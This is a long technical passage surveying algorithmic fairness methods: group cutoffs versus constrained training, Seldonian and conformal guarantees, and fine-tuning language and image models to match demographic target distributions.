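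The control is imprecise, and a target of 20% usually produced a rate of about 15% because the underlying classifiers made mistakes. On US income data, the method raised the ratio between the two genders' rates of positive predictions from 0.52 to 0.93, while accuracy fell from 89.8% to 88.6%. An older method that only reweights training examples did slightly better on both measures, with a ratio of 0.96 and 90.0% accuracy. The reason to use target labels is therefore to choose the rate of positive predictions. A lender that may use group cutoffs can also do this, for example by approving the top 40% of each group, although Kehrenberg and colleagues call the ability unique to their approach. *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels* (2018), an earlier version by the same three researchers, also accepts targets for the true positive and true negative rates.

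### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

Hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on group cutoffs. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested that claim in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* by training 11,000 models on six data sets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. They compared 20 setups, which used four standard types of model, each alone and combined with methods such as Agarwal's. They did not test Zafar's or Kehrenberg's methods.

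Cruz and Hardt found two mistakes in earlier comparisons. Researchers had usually required exactly equal error rates when setting cutoffs, but allowed some difference in error rates for the rival method. They had also given the two methods different underlying models, so a better model could look like a better way of enforcing the constraint.

For the first problem, they wrote a program that finds the best cutoffs for any chosen tolerance. For the second, they developed a new method called unprocessing. Suppose a constrained model is 80% accurate with a two-point gap in error rates, and an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a 20-point gap. Neither is clearly better. Unprocessing keeps the constrained model's scores but sets the group cutoffs that make it most accurate, ignoring the gap. If the constrained model still reaches only 81%, the ordinary model probably has better scores, and should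 also be more accurate once its own cutoffs reduce its gap to two points.

For each data set, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its group cutoffs to meet a range of tolerances. At every tolerance, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. Computing the cutoffs usually took seconds, whereas the reductions method took ten to a hundred times as long as training an ordinary model. In one example, a tolerance of five points removed the need for a lottery.

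Constrained training can still be useful. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model that Cruz and Hardt had trained with a fairness method and then unprocessed. A lender could reasonably try several kinds of training, keep the best scores and use the cutoffs to enforce the constraint.

The study covers only equal error rates, so it doesn't settle which method is best for demographic parity. All the data were tabular (rows of facts such as age and education), and Cruz and Hardt left text and images to future work. Standard models probably come close to the best possible predictions on tabular data, which is exactly when cutoffs should do well according to Hardt's theorem. Other researchers have constructed cases in which cutoffs are not the best choice.

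Both approaches remain in use. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) compares its method with Hardt's cutoffs and Agarwal's reductions. *FedFACT* (2025), which deals with organizations that train a shared model without pooling their data, calls the two approaches complementary. Cutoffs take little compute, but they leave the model's internal representation unchanged, which matters if anyone reuses it for another task. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* presents evidence from eight evaluations that cutoffs can help or harm.

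### Hiding the group label

The main practical objection to group cutoffs is that the lender must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. The lender may not have that information, or the law may prohibit using it. Constrained training seems to avoid the problem because the training program can use group labels that are not inputs to the finished model.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, 2017) reply that hiding the group label can make the treatment of individuals worse. A model that has to raise women's hiring rate without knowing who is a woman must rely on proxies. If the proxies identify women perfectly, the model can do anything group cutoffs could, so hiding the label achieves nothing. If they are imperfect, the model favors people whose records resemble a typical woman's.

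Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 invented job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on experience, and men had more of it on average. Women tended to have longer hair, which had not affected hiring. A model trained with Zafar's constraint nearly equalized men's and women's hiring rates by favoring applicants with long hair. The constraint caused the model to reject several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and to hire some long-haired men with less experience.

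A test using records from about 9,000 real applicants to a US master's program in computer science gave a milder version of the same result. The program had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections, and then trained models on the altered records. Adding the constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose records all looked more like a man's. The other inputs could be used to predict gender only slightly better than chance, but that was enough to cause this effect.

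They also compared the constraint with group cutoffs on five public data sets. The figures below are the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% means the rates are equal. In each row, the classifiers in the last two columns have the same accuracy.

| Data set | No constraint | Constraint, label hidden | Group cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
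| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees leaving | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Part of the difference comes from the covariance stand-in, which often can't reach parity at all. But Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for any given pair of approval rates, a rule that can't use the group label is at most as accurate as separate cutoffs for each group. Group cutoffs also never pass over a stronger applicant for a weaker one from the same group. Hiding the label gives employers an incentive to collect facts that predict gender but have nothing to do with the job, because using those facts can improve their results.

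The proof assumes that the lender knows everyone's true chance of repaying. In practice, estimates for a small group may be poor, and cutoffs based on them will be inaccurate too. The results also don't directly cover equal opportunity. Lipton and colleagues accept that separate cutoffs may themselves be a form of discrimination in some settings. Their argument is strongest against the idea that a model treats people alike because group membership isn't an input. If a lender has no group labels when it makes decisions, though, constrained training may be its best option.

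### Classifiers built on large language models

A company can now classify loan applications or online comments by sending them to a large language model with a short instruction. It usually can't retrain a model it rents. It could tell the model to treat groups equally, but Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) report in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* that such instructions work inconsistently, and that when one fails, the only remedy is to keep trying other wordings.

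Their own method uses the language model only to estimate probabilities. For each case, they ask it two kinds of multiple-choice question. To predict income, for example, they ask whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then what the person's race would be if the answer were yes, and if it were no. They take the probability the model gives each option and correct these probabilities using examples with known answers. A small separate classifier then learns to make the final decision under the constraint, using either post-processing or constrained training such as Agarwal's.

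Xian and colleagues tested this on three tabular and two text data sets, with GPT-4o and three open models from Meta and Google. The resulting classifiers had good accuracy and small gaps between groups. When training examples were scarce, they did better than fair classifiers trained on the open models' internal representations or directly on the tabular data. None of the tests used images. If a provider hides its model's probabilities, Xian and colleagues suggest using repeated answers or stated confidence instead.

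The system doesn't need to be given an applicant's race when it makes a decision, because the language model estimates it. This follows from theory, which shows that the most accurate rule that meets the constraint without seeing the group label depends on both the chance that each person belongs to each group and the chance of each outcome. Lipton's objection therefore still applies, since two people who are equally likely to repay can get different decisions because the model estimates a higher probability that one of them is Black. But the estimate is an explicit number, so an auditor can check how accurate it is and how much it changes each decision.

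## Guaranteeing that a constraint holds on new cases

A lender can adjust its model until the gap in approval rates between two groups of past applicants is below five percentage points, and still find a larger gap among next year's applicants. One reason is sampling error. Suppose the model's true gap is eight points, and the lender measures it on 500 past applicants from each group. If about half of all applicants get loans, the measured gap will be below five points roughly one time in six. Training makes this problem worse because it compares many models and favors those that appear to comply. With 20 models like this one and independent measurement errors, there is a 98% chance that at least one would appear to comply.

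The applicants may also change. *Fairness Transferability* (2022) uses data on US states to illustrate how shifts in income and demographics between 2014 and 2018 could make a classifier trained on the 2014 population less accurate and less fair. A good statistical test can account for chance variation in the sample, but a guarantee that covers such shifts also requires assumptions about what will change.

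### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published the full version of the framework they had outlined in 2017. With the training data D written in, their requirement on an algorithm a is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here a(D) is what the algorithm returns after training on D. As before, g is the user's measure of bad behavior and δ is the permitted failure probability. If a lender tolerates a five-point gap between the two groups' approval rates, g is the absolute difference between those rates, minus 0.05. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it meets the requirement. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

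The formula's 95% probability means that if many lenders each drew their own records from the same population and ran the algorithm, at most about 5% of them would end up with a model that breaks the limit. It describes the algorithm rather than any one finished model, which either complies or doesn't. Each constraint has its own δ, so with five constraints at 5% each, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 25%.

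Users only have to specify the behavior they object to, without knowing which models avoid it. *AI Safety*, a web page by the same researchers at the University of Massachusetts, gives the example of a user who types |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1 to keep the false negative rates for males and females within 0.1 of each other. For a program that adjusts insulin doses, the user could mark the days on which a patient's blood sugar fell too low.

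The algorithm returns "no solution found" when the data are too few to support the guarantee, or when the user has asked for something impossible, such as a combination of criteria that the theorems on risk scores rule out. This output satisfies the formula, so an algorithm that never returned a model would comply but be useless. Returning no solution works well when the user can fall back on an existing rule, such as a doctor's current prescription. Thomas and colleagues accept that the framework may not be viable when someone has to make a decision and has no such rule.

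### Choosing a candidate and testing it

The algorithms in the 2019 paper work in three steps:

1. Split the data. The algorithms for predicting grades use 20% of the records to choose a model and keep 80% for testing it.
2. Select a candidate. Using only the first part, the algorithm looks for the most accurate model that it expects to pass the test. One version doubles the margin of error when it makes this prediction, because a model that barely seems to comply will often fail.
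3. Run the safety test. On the second part, the algorithm computes an upper bound that g will exceed with probability at most δ. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Splitting the records makes the guarantee valid because the algorithm tests a single candidate once, on records it did not use to choose that candidate. If it tested every model at the 5% level and kept one that passed, the chance of returning a bad model could be as high as 5% times the number of models. For the same reason, a lender that gets "no solution found", changes some settings and tests again on the same records no longer has the guarantee.

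One way to compute the bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of results within a known range. If a lender measures an approval rate on n independent applicants, the true rate is higher than the measured one by more than

√(ln(1/δ′) / 2n)

with probability at most δ′, and the same goes for being lower. Suppose the candidate's measured gap is 0.02, the limit is 0.05 and the permitted failure probability is 0.05. Either group's measured rate could be too high or too low. That makes four tails, so each gets δ′ = 0.0125.

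| Applicants per group in the test | Margin for each rate | Upper bound on the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0468 | 0.02 + 2 × 0.0468 = 0.114 | No solution found |
| 10,000 | 0.0148 | 0.02 + 2 × 0.0148 = 0.0496 | Model returned |

The model was refused at 1,000 applicants because there were too few cases to rule out a gap above the limit, which is not evidence that the model is unfair. The smallest sample that would pass is about 9,740 per group. This rises only to about 13,300 if the permitted failure probability is reduced from 5% to 1%, but to nearly 88,000 if the candidate's measured gap is 0.04. It is therefore better to choose a candidate well inside the limit, even if it is a little less accurate.

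Hoeffding's inequality requires so much data because its bound holds even for the worst possible distribution. Student's t-test, which is standard in much of science, gives tighter bounds by assuming that the sample average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. In a simulation with invented job applicants, the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 records to return a model more than half the time. The t-test version needed around 10,000 and still broke the limit less than 5% of the time.

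### The student records

The 43,303 student records described earlier come from Brazil, and the grades are averages for the first three semesters on a four-point scale. With the standard methods, the average errors for men and women differed by 0.27 or 0.28 points. The basic t-test algorithm reduced the difference to 0.03 but made slightly larger errors overall. Ordinary regression with an added penalty for the difference reduced it to 0.26 when the penalty had a weight of 0.1, and to 0.04 when the weight was 1. A user would have had no easy way to know which weight to pick, whereas a limit in grade points is easy to understand.

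The t-test algorithm returned a model in all 43,303 runs of this experiment. But each run left out just one student, so the training sets were almost identical, and all the runs together provide little more evidence than one successful run.

A second experiment is better evidence for the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues trained models to predict whether a student's average would be 3.0 or higher, without using gender as an input. For each of several training set sizes they ran 250 trials, each with a fresh sample of students, and checked the resulting models on a larger sample of the others. The permitted failure probability was 5%, and there were five constraints on how men and women could differ:

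| What the constraint compares | Common name | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of positive predictions, as a ratio | Disparate impact | At least 0.80 |
| Rates of positive predictions, as a difference | Demographic parity | At most 0.15 |
| False negative rates | Equal opportunity | At most 0.20 |
| False positive rates | Predictive equality | At most 0.20 |
| Both error rates | Equalized odds | At most 0.35 |

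The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms had failure rates below 5% for every constraint and every amount of data. Standard classifiers typically broke the limits regardless of the amount of training data. Thomas and colleagues also tested Agarwal's reductions method and Zafar's covariance constraint. With small training sets, both often returned models that broke the limits, even for the criteria they were designed to enforce.

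The comparison favors the Seldonian algorithms in some respects. Zafar's method targets only disparate impact, and the reductions software didn't support three of the five constraints, so it was run with equalized odds instead. Both methods also had to return a model every time, whereas a Seldonian algorithm could decline to return one, which counted as a success. The Seldonian algorithms sometimes returned few models or less accurate ones when they had little data, but with enough data they consistently returned models about as accurate as the best alternatives. The limits were also fairly loose. Positive prediction rates of 60% and 45% for two groups would satisfy the demographic parity limit, and a lender with a five-point limit would need far more records.

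### What the guarantee doesn't cover

Thomas and colleagues don't claim to give machines human values or to prevent harms that the user never considered. For example, a limit on the gap between men and women doesn't protect poorer students unless someone adds a constraint for them. Any errors in the records also carry over to the guarantee, as they do to the fairness criteria.

Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, free software for building these algorithms, doesn't support random forests or support vector machines, two common types of model. The project also lists later research on corrupted training data and on machine-checked proofs of the guarantees. The most important assumption behind the guarantees is that new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

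### When the population changes

A gap in approval rates can grow even if nobody's behavior changes. Suppose a lender's model approves men and women at the same rate in the north of a country, but at rates ten points apart in the south. If 20% of both the men and the women in the training data live in the south, the overall gap is two points. In a city where 70% of each group come from the south, the gap is seven points.

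Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, extended the safety test to this problem with a family of algorithms called Shifty. As *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) explains, the user states the new population's proportions, exactly or as ranges, and doesn't need data from the new place. The algorithm then computes its upper bound for that population. If the southern share could be from 10% to 40%, the lender in the example would have to plan for a gap of four points, plus the margin of error. In tests on US census data and university entrance exams, Giguere and colleagues found that Shifty's models avoided bias after such a shift, unlike those from existing methods. The approach does not cover changes within a group, such as a recession that affects only southern applicants.

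Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, seek a guarantee that holds across a whole range of group proportions at once. If a share π of the population belongs to group 1, the overall approval rate is

P(π) = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

where r₀ and r₁ are the approval rates in groups 0 and 1. With rates of 80% and 40%, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as group 1 grows from nobody to everybody. The slope of this line is the demographic parity gap. A limit on the gap flattens the line but doesn't determine its height, so Taturyan and colleagues also require the overall rate to stay close to a chosen target. They train 30 models on data reweighted to different group proportions, then look for the blend with the lowest estimated error that meets this requirement.

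They trained one such blend on income data from California and applied it to 11 other states. In every state, its rate of positive predictions stayed closer to the target than the rival methods' rates did. The rate still varied somewhat because the states differed in more than their racial makeup. The extra requirement can also reduce accuracy. On one census benchmark, the method lost more accuracy than its rivals when the limit on the gap was tight.

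### Effects that appear later

A lender can meet its constraint on every new applicant and still leave some of them worse off. In the earlier example of a lender with 60 loans to make, demographic parity meant lending to ten people in group B who each had a 60% chance of repaying. The lender would expect four of them to default, and defaulting might hurt them more than being refused. Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that decisions that meet common fairness criteria can harm the group they are meant to protect, but their analysis assumed that the exact relationship between decisions and later well-being was known.

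Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replaced that assumption with records of what happened after past decisions. Their algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), is Seldonian, with

g(θ) = τ − E[I | group A]

where I is a later outcome, such as an applicant's savings rate after two years, and τ is the lowest acceptable average. The lender could set τ to the average under its current model, so that group A would be no worse off under a new one.

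The records only show outcomes under the old model, so ELF reweights them. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 50% of the time and the new one would approve them 75% of the time, each approved applicant of that kind counts 1.5 times and each refused one counts 0.5 times. This works only if the old model had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. A lender that always refused applicants below a fixed cutoff has no records of how they would have fared with a loan.

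Weber and colleagues tested ELF by using US data to predict which young people leaving foster care would have a full-time job. They required that neither Black nor White youths be worse off than under the old classifier, and allowed a 10% chance of failure for each group. In 500 trials for each amount of data, ELF never returned a model that violated either requirement. With 4,096 training cases, it returned a model 91% of the time. Methods that enforce ordinary fairness criteria always violated the requirement for Black youths, but they weren't designed to meet it.

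The features were real, but Weber and colleagues generated the later outcomes with a formula that combined the classifier's prediction with random noise. The experiment supports the statistical method but doesn't show that anyone can measure real long-term effects well enough to use it. Relying on old records is also riskier here than elsewhere, because measuring an effect after ten years requires records of decisions made ten years ago, and the same decision may affect people differently today.

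### Limiting the average instead

Conformal methods use a held-out sample to choose a cutoff or setting that keeps errors within a stated limit. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, apply this idea to replacing a safe existing system with an improved but untested one. Their method caps how much more likely any given output can become than it was under the old system. Raising the cap lets behavior move away from the old system's and toward the new one's. The method starts with the most cautious cap and raises it as long as the risk, estimated from reweighted records of the old system, stays within the limit.

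The conformal guarantee is that the expected loss is at most α, while a Seldonian guarantee limits the probability of returning a system that violates the constraint. Suppose the loss is the share of answers that contain a false claim, and the limit is 5%. If half of all possible calibration samples led to systems with 1% false answers and the other half to systems with 9%, the average would be 5% and the conformal guarantee would hold. A Seldonian algorithm with the same limit and a δ of 5% could return a system above the limit at most one time in 20, but its guarantee wouldn't restrict how far above the limit that system was.

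A conformal guarantee suits an operator who runs many systems and cares about total harm. A regulator that inspects one lender's model would probably prefer a Seldonian guarantee. Prinster and colleagues' method can also handle uncertainty by falling back toward the old system instead of returning nothing. But the old system must already be safe, which rules out one whose outputs miss the target.

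### Language models

Researchers have now applied both kinds of guarantee to language models. Prinster and colleagues used a conformal method to limit the share of false claims among those the system kept in answers to medical questions. The method came closer to the chosen limit than existing methods and kept more of the true claims.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian safety test to the usual training of chatbots on human preferences. They used people's comparisons of pairs of responses to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness. They then trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score, plus a margin for uncertainty, below a limit. Finally, the chatbot had to pass the safety test, a t-test on prompts set aside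 for the purpose.

With a permitted failure probability of 10%, none of 30 trials on a small model (1.5 billion parameters) produced a chatbot that broke the limit. This is only just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. In one run at each of five limits on a larger model, the method met all five, while an earlier method without the margin or the final test missed the two strictest. The margin and final test didn't seem to make the chatbot less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged its responses more helpful than the earlier method's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

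The limit applies to average harm, so individual responses can still be very harmful. Harm is also measured by a learned score, which may miss harms that people would notice. Chittepu and colleagues add that the guarantee assumes prompts stay the same after release, but users may reword requests to get around the model's training.

Neither study set a target for who appears in a system's outputs, but the same kind of test could check such a target. If exactly half of the pictures sampled for a prompt show women, then by Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 pictures are enough to establish with 95% confidence that the generator's long-run share of women for that prompt is between 45% and 55%. Pictures are much easier to collect than loan records, so getting a large enough sample would rarely be the main difficulty. The least reliable part of the test would again be the attribute classifier.

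## Training a generative model to match a target

A generative model makes up its own cases, unlike a lender, who chooses among existing applicants, so developers can retrain the model to produce some kinds of output more often. Khalifa and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they had trained further on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Judging by the pronouns, only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women, and the researchers wanted to raise that to 50%.

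### Why scoring each output fails

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to steer a model, trains it to earn a high average score, or reward. Suppose a biography of a woman earns R_w and any other biography earns R_o. If a share s of the biographies are about women, the average reward is

s × R_w + (1 − s) × R_o

Expected reward is linear in the share s, so no values of R_w and R_o make 50% better than every other share. The best share is 100% if R_w is higher and 0% if R_o is higher. If the two are equal, every share is equally good, and the reward does not push the share away from 7.4%.

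When every text gets a slightly different score, the model does best by writing the top-scoring text every time. Khalifa and colleagues saw nearly this result when they trained a model to write very positive sentences. They rewarded texts that were both positive and likely under the original model, and the trained model wrote the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples.

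Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, worked out where this leads. The best trade-off gives each text x a probability proportional to

a(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where a(x) is its probability under the original model, r(x) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. A mix is now possible. With a reward of 1 for women's biographies and 0 for the rest, a β of about 0.4 would bring the share of women from 7.4% to 50%. But the same β would take a prompt that starts at 30% women to 84%. A developer would have to work backward from the target to find the right setting for each prompt.

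### The closest distribution that meets the target

Khalifa and colleagues calculate the setting from the target. The target is a moment constraint, meaning a required average for some feature of the texts. Here the feature φ(x) is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and it must average 0.5.

Many distributions satisfy it, including one that alternates between two fixed sentences. To keep the original model's fluency and variety, Khalifa and colleagues choose the distribution p with the smallest KL divergence from the original, KL(p‖a). A theorem from information theory shows that there is exactly one, and that for a constraint like this it has an exponential form:

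p(x) ∝ a(x) × e^(λφ(x))

The formula multiplies the probability of every woman's biography by the same factor and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, so the relative frequencies of texts within each group don't change. Any other distribution that meets the constraint is further from the original than p is, by exactly its divergence from p. With several constraints, the exponent becomes a sum, with one λ for each feature.

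In the biography example, women's biographies need a weight that makes their 7.4% count as much as the other 92.6%:

e^λ = 0.926 / 0.074 = 12.5

After rescaling, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely as before, and every other biography is 0.54 times as likely. The divergence from the original model is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.926) = 0.65 nats

No model with an even split can be closer to the original. Writing only about women would require at least 2.6 nats.

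This division doesn't work when several features overlap. Khalifa and colleagues instead drew 20,000 texts from the original model, weighted them by the formula, and adjusted the λs until the weighted averages were near the targets.

The formula still can't write anything. It assigns weights to whole texts, while a language model picks one token at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model, π, to imitate p:

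1. Draw a text x from a sampling model q, which at first is the original model.
2. Compute its weight, a(x)e^(λφ(x)) / q(x).
3. Adjust π to make x more likely, in proportion to that weight.
4. Whenever π has come closer to p than q is, replace q with the current π.

Step 3 is a policy gradient update, as in reinforcement learning, except that the weight depends on how often the sampling model already produces the text. At the start, women's biographies have a weight of 12.5 and all others a weight of 1. Once π and q both match p, every text has the same weight (about 1.85) and the updates cancel out on average. Step 4 speeds up training, especially when the desired feature is rare.

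### How close training came

The share of women rose from 7.4% to 35.6% according to the paper's text, or 36.7% according to its table, well short of the 50% target. The search for λ may explain part of the shortfall, because it stops when the squared error falls below 0.01. With a single constraint, it can therefore stop at a share of 40%.

Khalifa and colleagues also set targets for four subjects at once. Art rose from about 10% of biographies to 31.6% and science from 1.5% to about 20%, when both should have reached 40%. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and business from 10.9% to 10.2%, both close to their target of 10%. In a further set of tests, every biography had to be about one subject and half had to be about women:

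| Required subject | On the subject before | On the subject after (target 100%) | About women after (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The rarest subject had the worst results on both counts. If subject and gender were independent in the original model, fewer than one biography in 1,000 was about a woman in science, so a sample of 20,000 would contain only about 18 such biographies.

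Korbak and colleagues later made the training less noisy by subtracting a baseline from the weights, so that they average zero. On the gender-balancing task, this cut the trained model's divergence from p from 0.74 to 0.33. Its score for meeting the constraint hardly changed, from 0.80 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is best. The researchers kept the same stopping rule for λ, so p itself may still have been short of an even split.

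### Choosing the category first

*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into two easier ones. The method gives the model a steering token for each category, such as one for men and one for women. The model first picks a token and then writes its answer.

One part of the training reduces the KL divergence between the tokens' probabilities and the target. The other part trains the text to match its token, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. The distributional constraint now applies only to the choice among a few tokens. The requirement that each text fit its token is a pointwise constraint, which is well suited to scoring outputs one at a time.

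Jiang and colleagues tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on short answers about people in 39 British and American occupations. The targets for gender were either the real workforce or an even split, and those for race and sentiment were even. The table gives the average gap between a category's actual share and its target share, over all the tests:

| Method | Qwen 7B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B | Llama 1B |
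|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.267 | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.280 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.311 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| Preference optimization | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Steering tokens | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which here means training on example answers in the target proportions, achieves much of the improvement by itself, but steering tokens do better on average for every model. For gender, their advantage is mostly on workforce targets, where they had the smaller error in seven of eight comparisons, compared with four of eight on even targets. With American occupations, for example, Qwen 7B's error for the workforce target was 0.247 after fine-tuning and 0.086 with steering tokens. For an even split, it was 0.051 after fine-tuning and 0.061 with steering tokens.

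Three of the four models improved more on even targets than on workforce targets, because their outputs were already closer to the real workforce without intervention. For British occupations, steering tokens cut Qwen 7B's gender error from 0.308 to 0.046 when the target was an even split, but only from 0.132 to 0.093 when it was the workforce. Qwen 1.5B's error on the American workforce target barely changed, going from 0.159 to 0.158.

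The meaning of these errors depends on the number of categories. For gender, an error of 0.05 means the share of women is off by five points. For race, which has five categories, Qwen 7B's error of 0.111 means about 28 of every 100 answers would have to change category to match the target.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training chatbots, produced larger errors than no training. When the target was an even gender split, its error was 0.500 for all four models in both countries. This is the worst possible score and means that every answer for a given occupation gave the same gender.

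DPO learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Jiang and colleagues attribute its failure to produce an even gender split to its tendency to converge on a single best response, since an even split requires two kinds of answer to stay equally common. The DPO formula also does not include a target share. If men and women win equally often, its ideal solution keeps the model's original odds, whether those are 50/50 or 90/10. In the training runs, however, the model moved entirely to one gender. The same collapse appeared in some tests when Jiang and colleagues replaced KTO with DPO in their own method, or removed the part that calibrates the tokens.

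### Assigning target categories to pictures

For images, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, compare whole batches of pictures with the target. Their distributional alignment loss works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of pictures from one prompt.
2. Use an attribute classifier to estimate the probability that each picture shows a woman.
3. Draw a random set of labels from the target distribution and assign them to the pictures so that the total change is as small as possible.
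4. Average over all such draws, which gives each picture a target category and a level of confidence in it.
5. Train the model to move each picture toward its target category, skipping those with low confidence.

Suppose a batch of ten pictures shows eight men and two women, and the target is an even split. When the pictures are ranked by how likely they are to show a woman, the top four receive the label "woman" in at least 83% of draws, and the bottom four receive "man" just as often. The fifth and sixth get their more common label in only 62% of draws. With a confidence threshold of 80%, training ignores those two, leaves the two women as they are, and pushes the two most feminine-looking men toward "woman".

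Two further terms keep each picture similar to what the original model would have generated from the same random noise, and keep faces realistic. Shen and colleagues also had to simplify the calculation of how to adjust the model. Their generator, Stable Diffusion, starts from noise and removes it over many steps, and the exact calculation through all the steps was so unstable that a trial run made no progress in 1,000 rounds.

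The model was trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. Training on gender alone reduced the average gap between the shares of men and women from 0.67 to 0.23, roughly from an 84/16 split to 62/38. Training on gender and race together reduced the gender gap further, to 0.16, and the average gap between four racial groups from 0.42 to 0.09. Training on race alone did not reduce the gender gap, which was 0.74 afterwards. Even a perfectly balanced generator would have a measured gender gap of about 0.10, because gender was measured from only 60 pictures per prompt.

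The method can also use uneven targets. Shen and colleagues set a target of 25% of people looking older than about 39, and got 24.8% on average. The average before training was already 20.2%, but the share varied widely between occupations, and senators always looked old. Training cut the standard deviation across occupations from 26 percentage points to 9. The researchers also applied the age target within each combination of gender and race, so that the model couldn't meet it by making all the young people white women and all the old people Black men.

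### Preferring one set of pictures to another

In *PopAlign*, a later method, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) adapt preference optimization to compare sets of pictures. Their starting model, SDXL, drew six women in 100 pictures of a doctor and none in 100 pictures of an engineer, so generating more sets would rarely have produced a balanced one. They instead built the preferred sets from more specific prompts, such as "female engineer" and "Asian male engineer", and the rejected sets from the plain prompt. During training, both kinds of set had the plain prompt as their caption. The target is therefore implicit in the make-up of the preferred sets.

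Scoring whole sets takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues derived an approximation that handles one picture at a time. It raises the probability of pictures from preferred sets and lowers that of pictures from rejected sets. On 100 new prompts, the distance from the ideal distribution fell from 0.417 to 0.184 for gender and from 0.666 to 0.258 for race. If the ideal is an even split, a gender distance of 0.184 corresponds to a split of about 63/37. Training only on the preferred pictures left larger distances (0.307 for gender and 0.471 for race) and produced pictures that matched their prompts less well.

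Users who specify a gender or race still need to get what they ask for. SDXL followed such requests in 99.8% of cases before this training and 98.0% after.

### Teaching random sampling in general

All of these methods train a model for particular attributes. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can learn to follow distributions in general. They trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a stated mathematical distribution. They used 24 families of distributions for training and kept another 12 for testing.

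This training has a soft-target version and a hard-target version. The soft-target version calculates the correct probability of every possible next token and trains the model to match it. Suppose the request is for a whole number from 1 to 12, all equally likely, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 4/12, because four of the numbers (1, 10, 11 and 12) begin with it. After that 1, the model should stop or add a 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/4. The hard-target version draws numbers from the distribution and trains on them as ordinary examples, which takes about ten times as many updates as the soft-target version.

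Both versions worked on the unseen families, which included a choice among six options with stated probabilities. Across all tests, the typical error (Wasserstein distance) fell by a factor of two to four. The two versions performed about equally well with the same number of updates.

Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues made each of 102 open-ended requests 100 times, asking for things such as a random city or animal. With soft targets, the share of distinct answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 11% to 49%. The share rose for eight of the 12 models and fell for three of the smallest. These requests had no stated target, so the test measured variety rather than how closely the answers matched a target.

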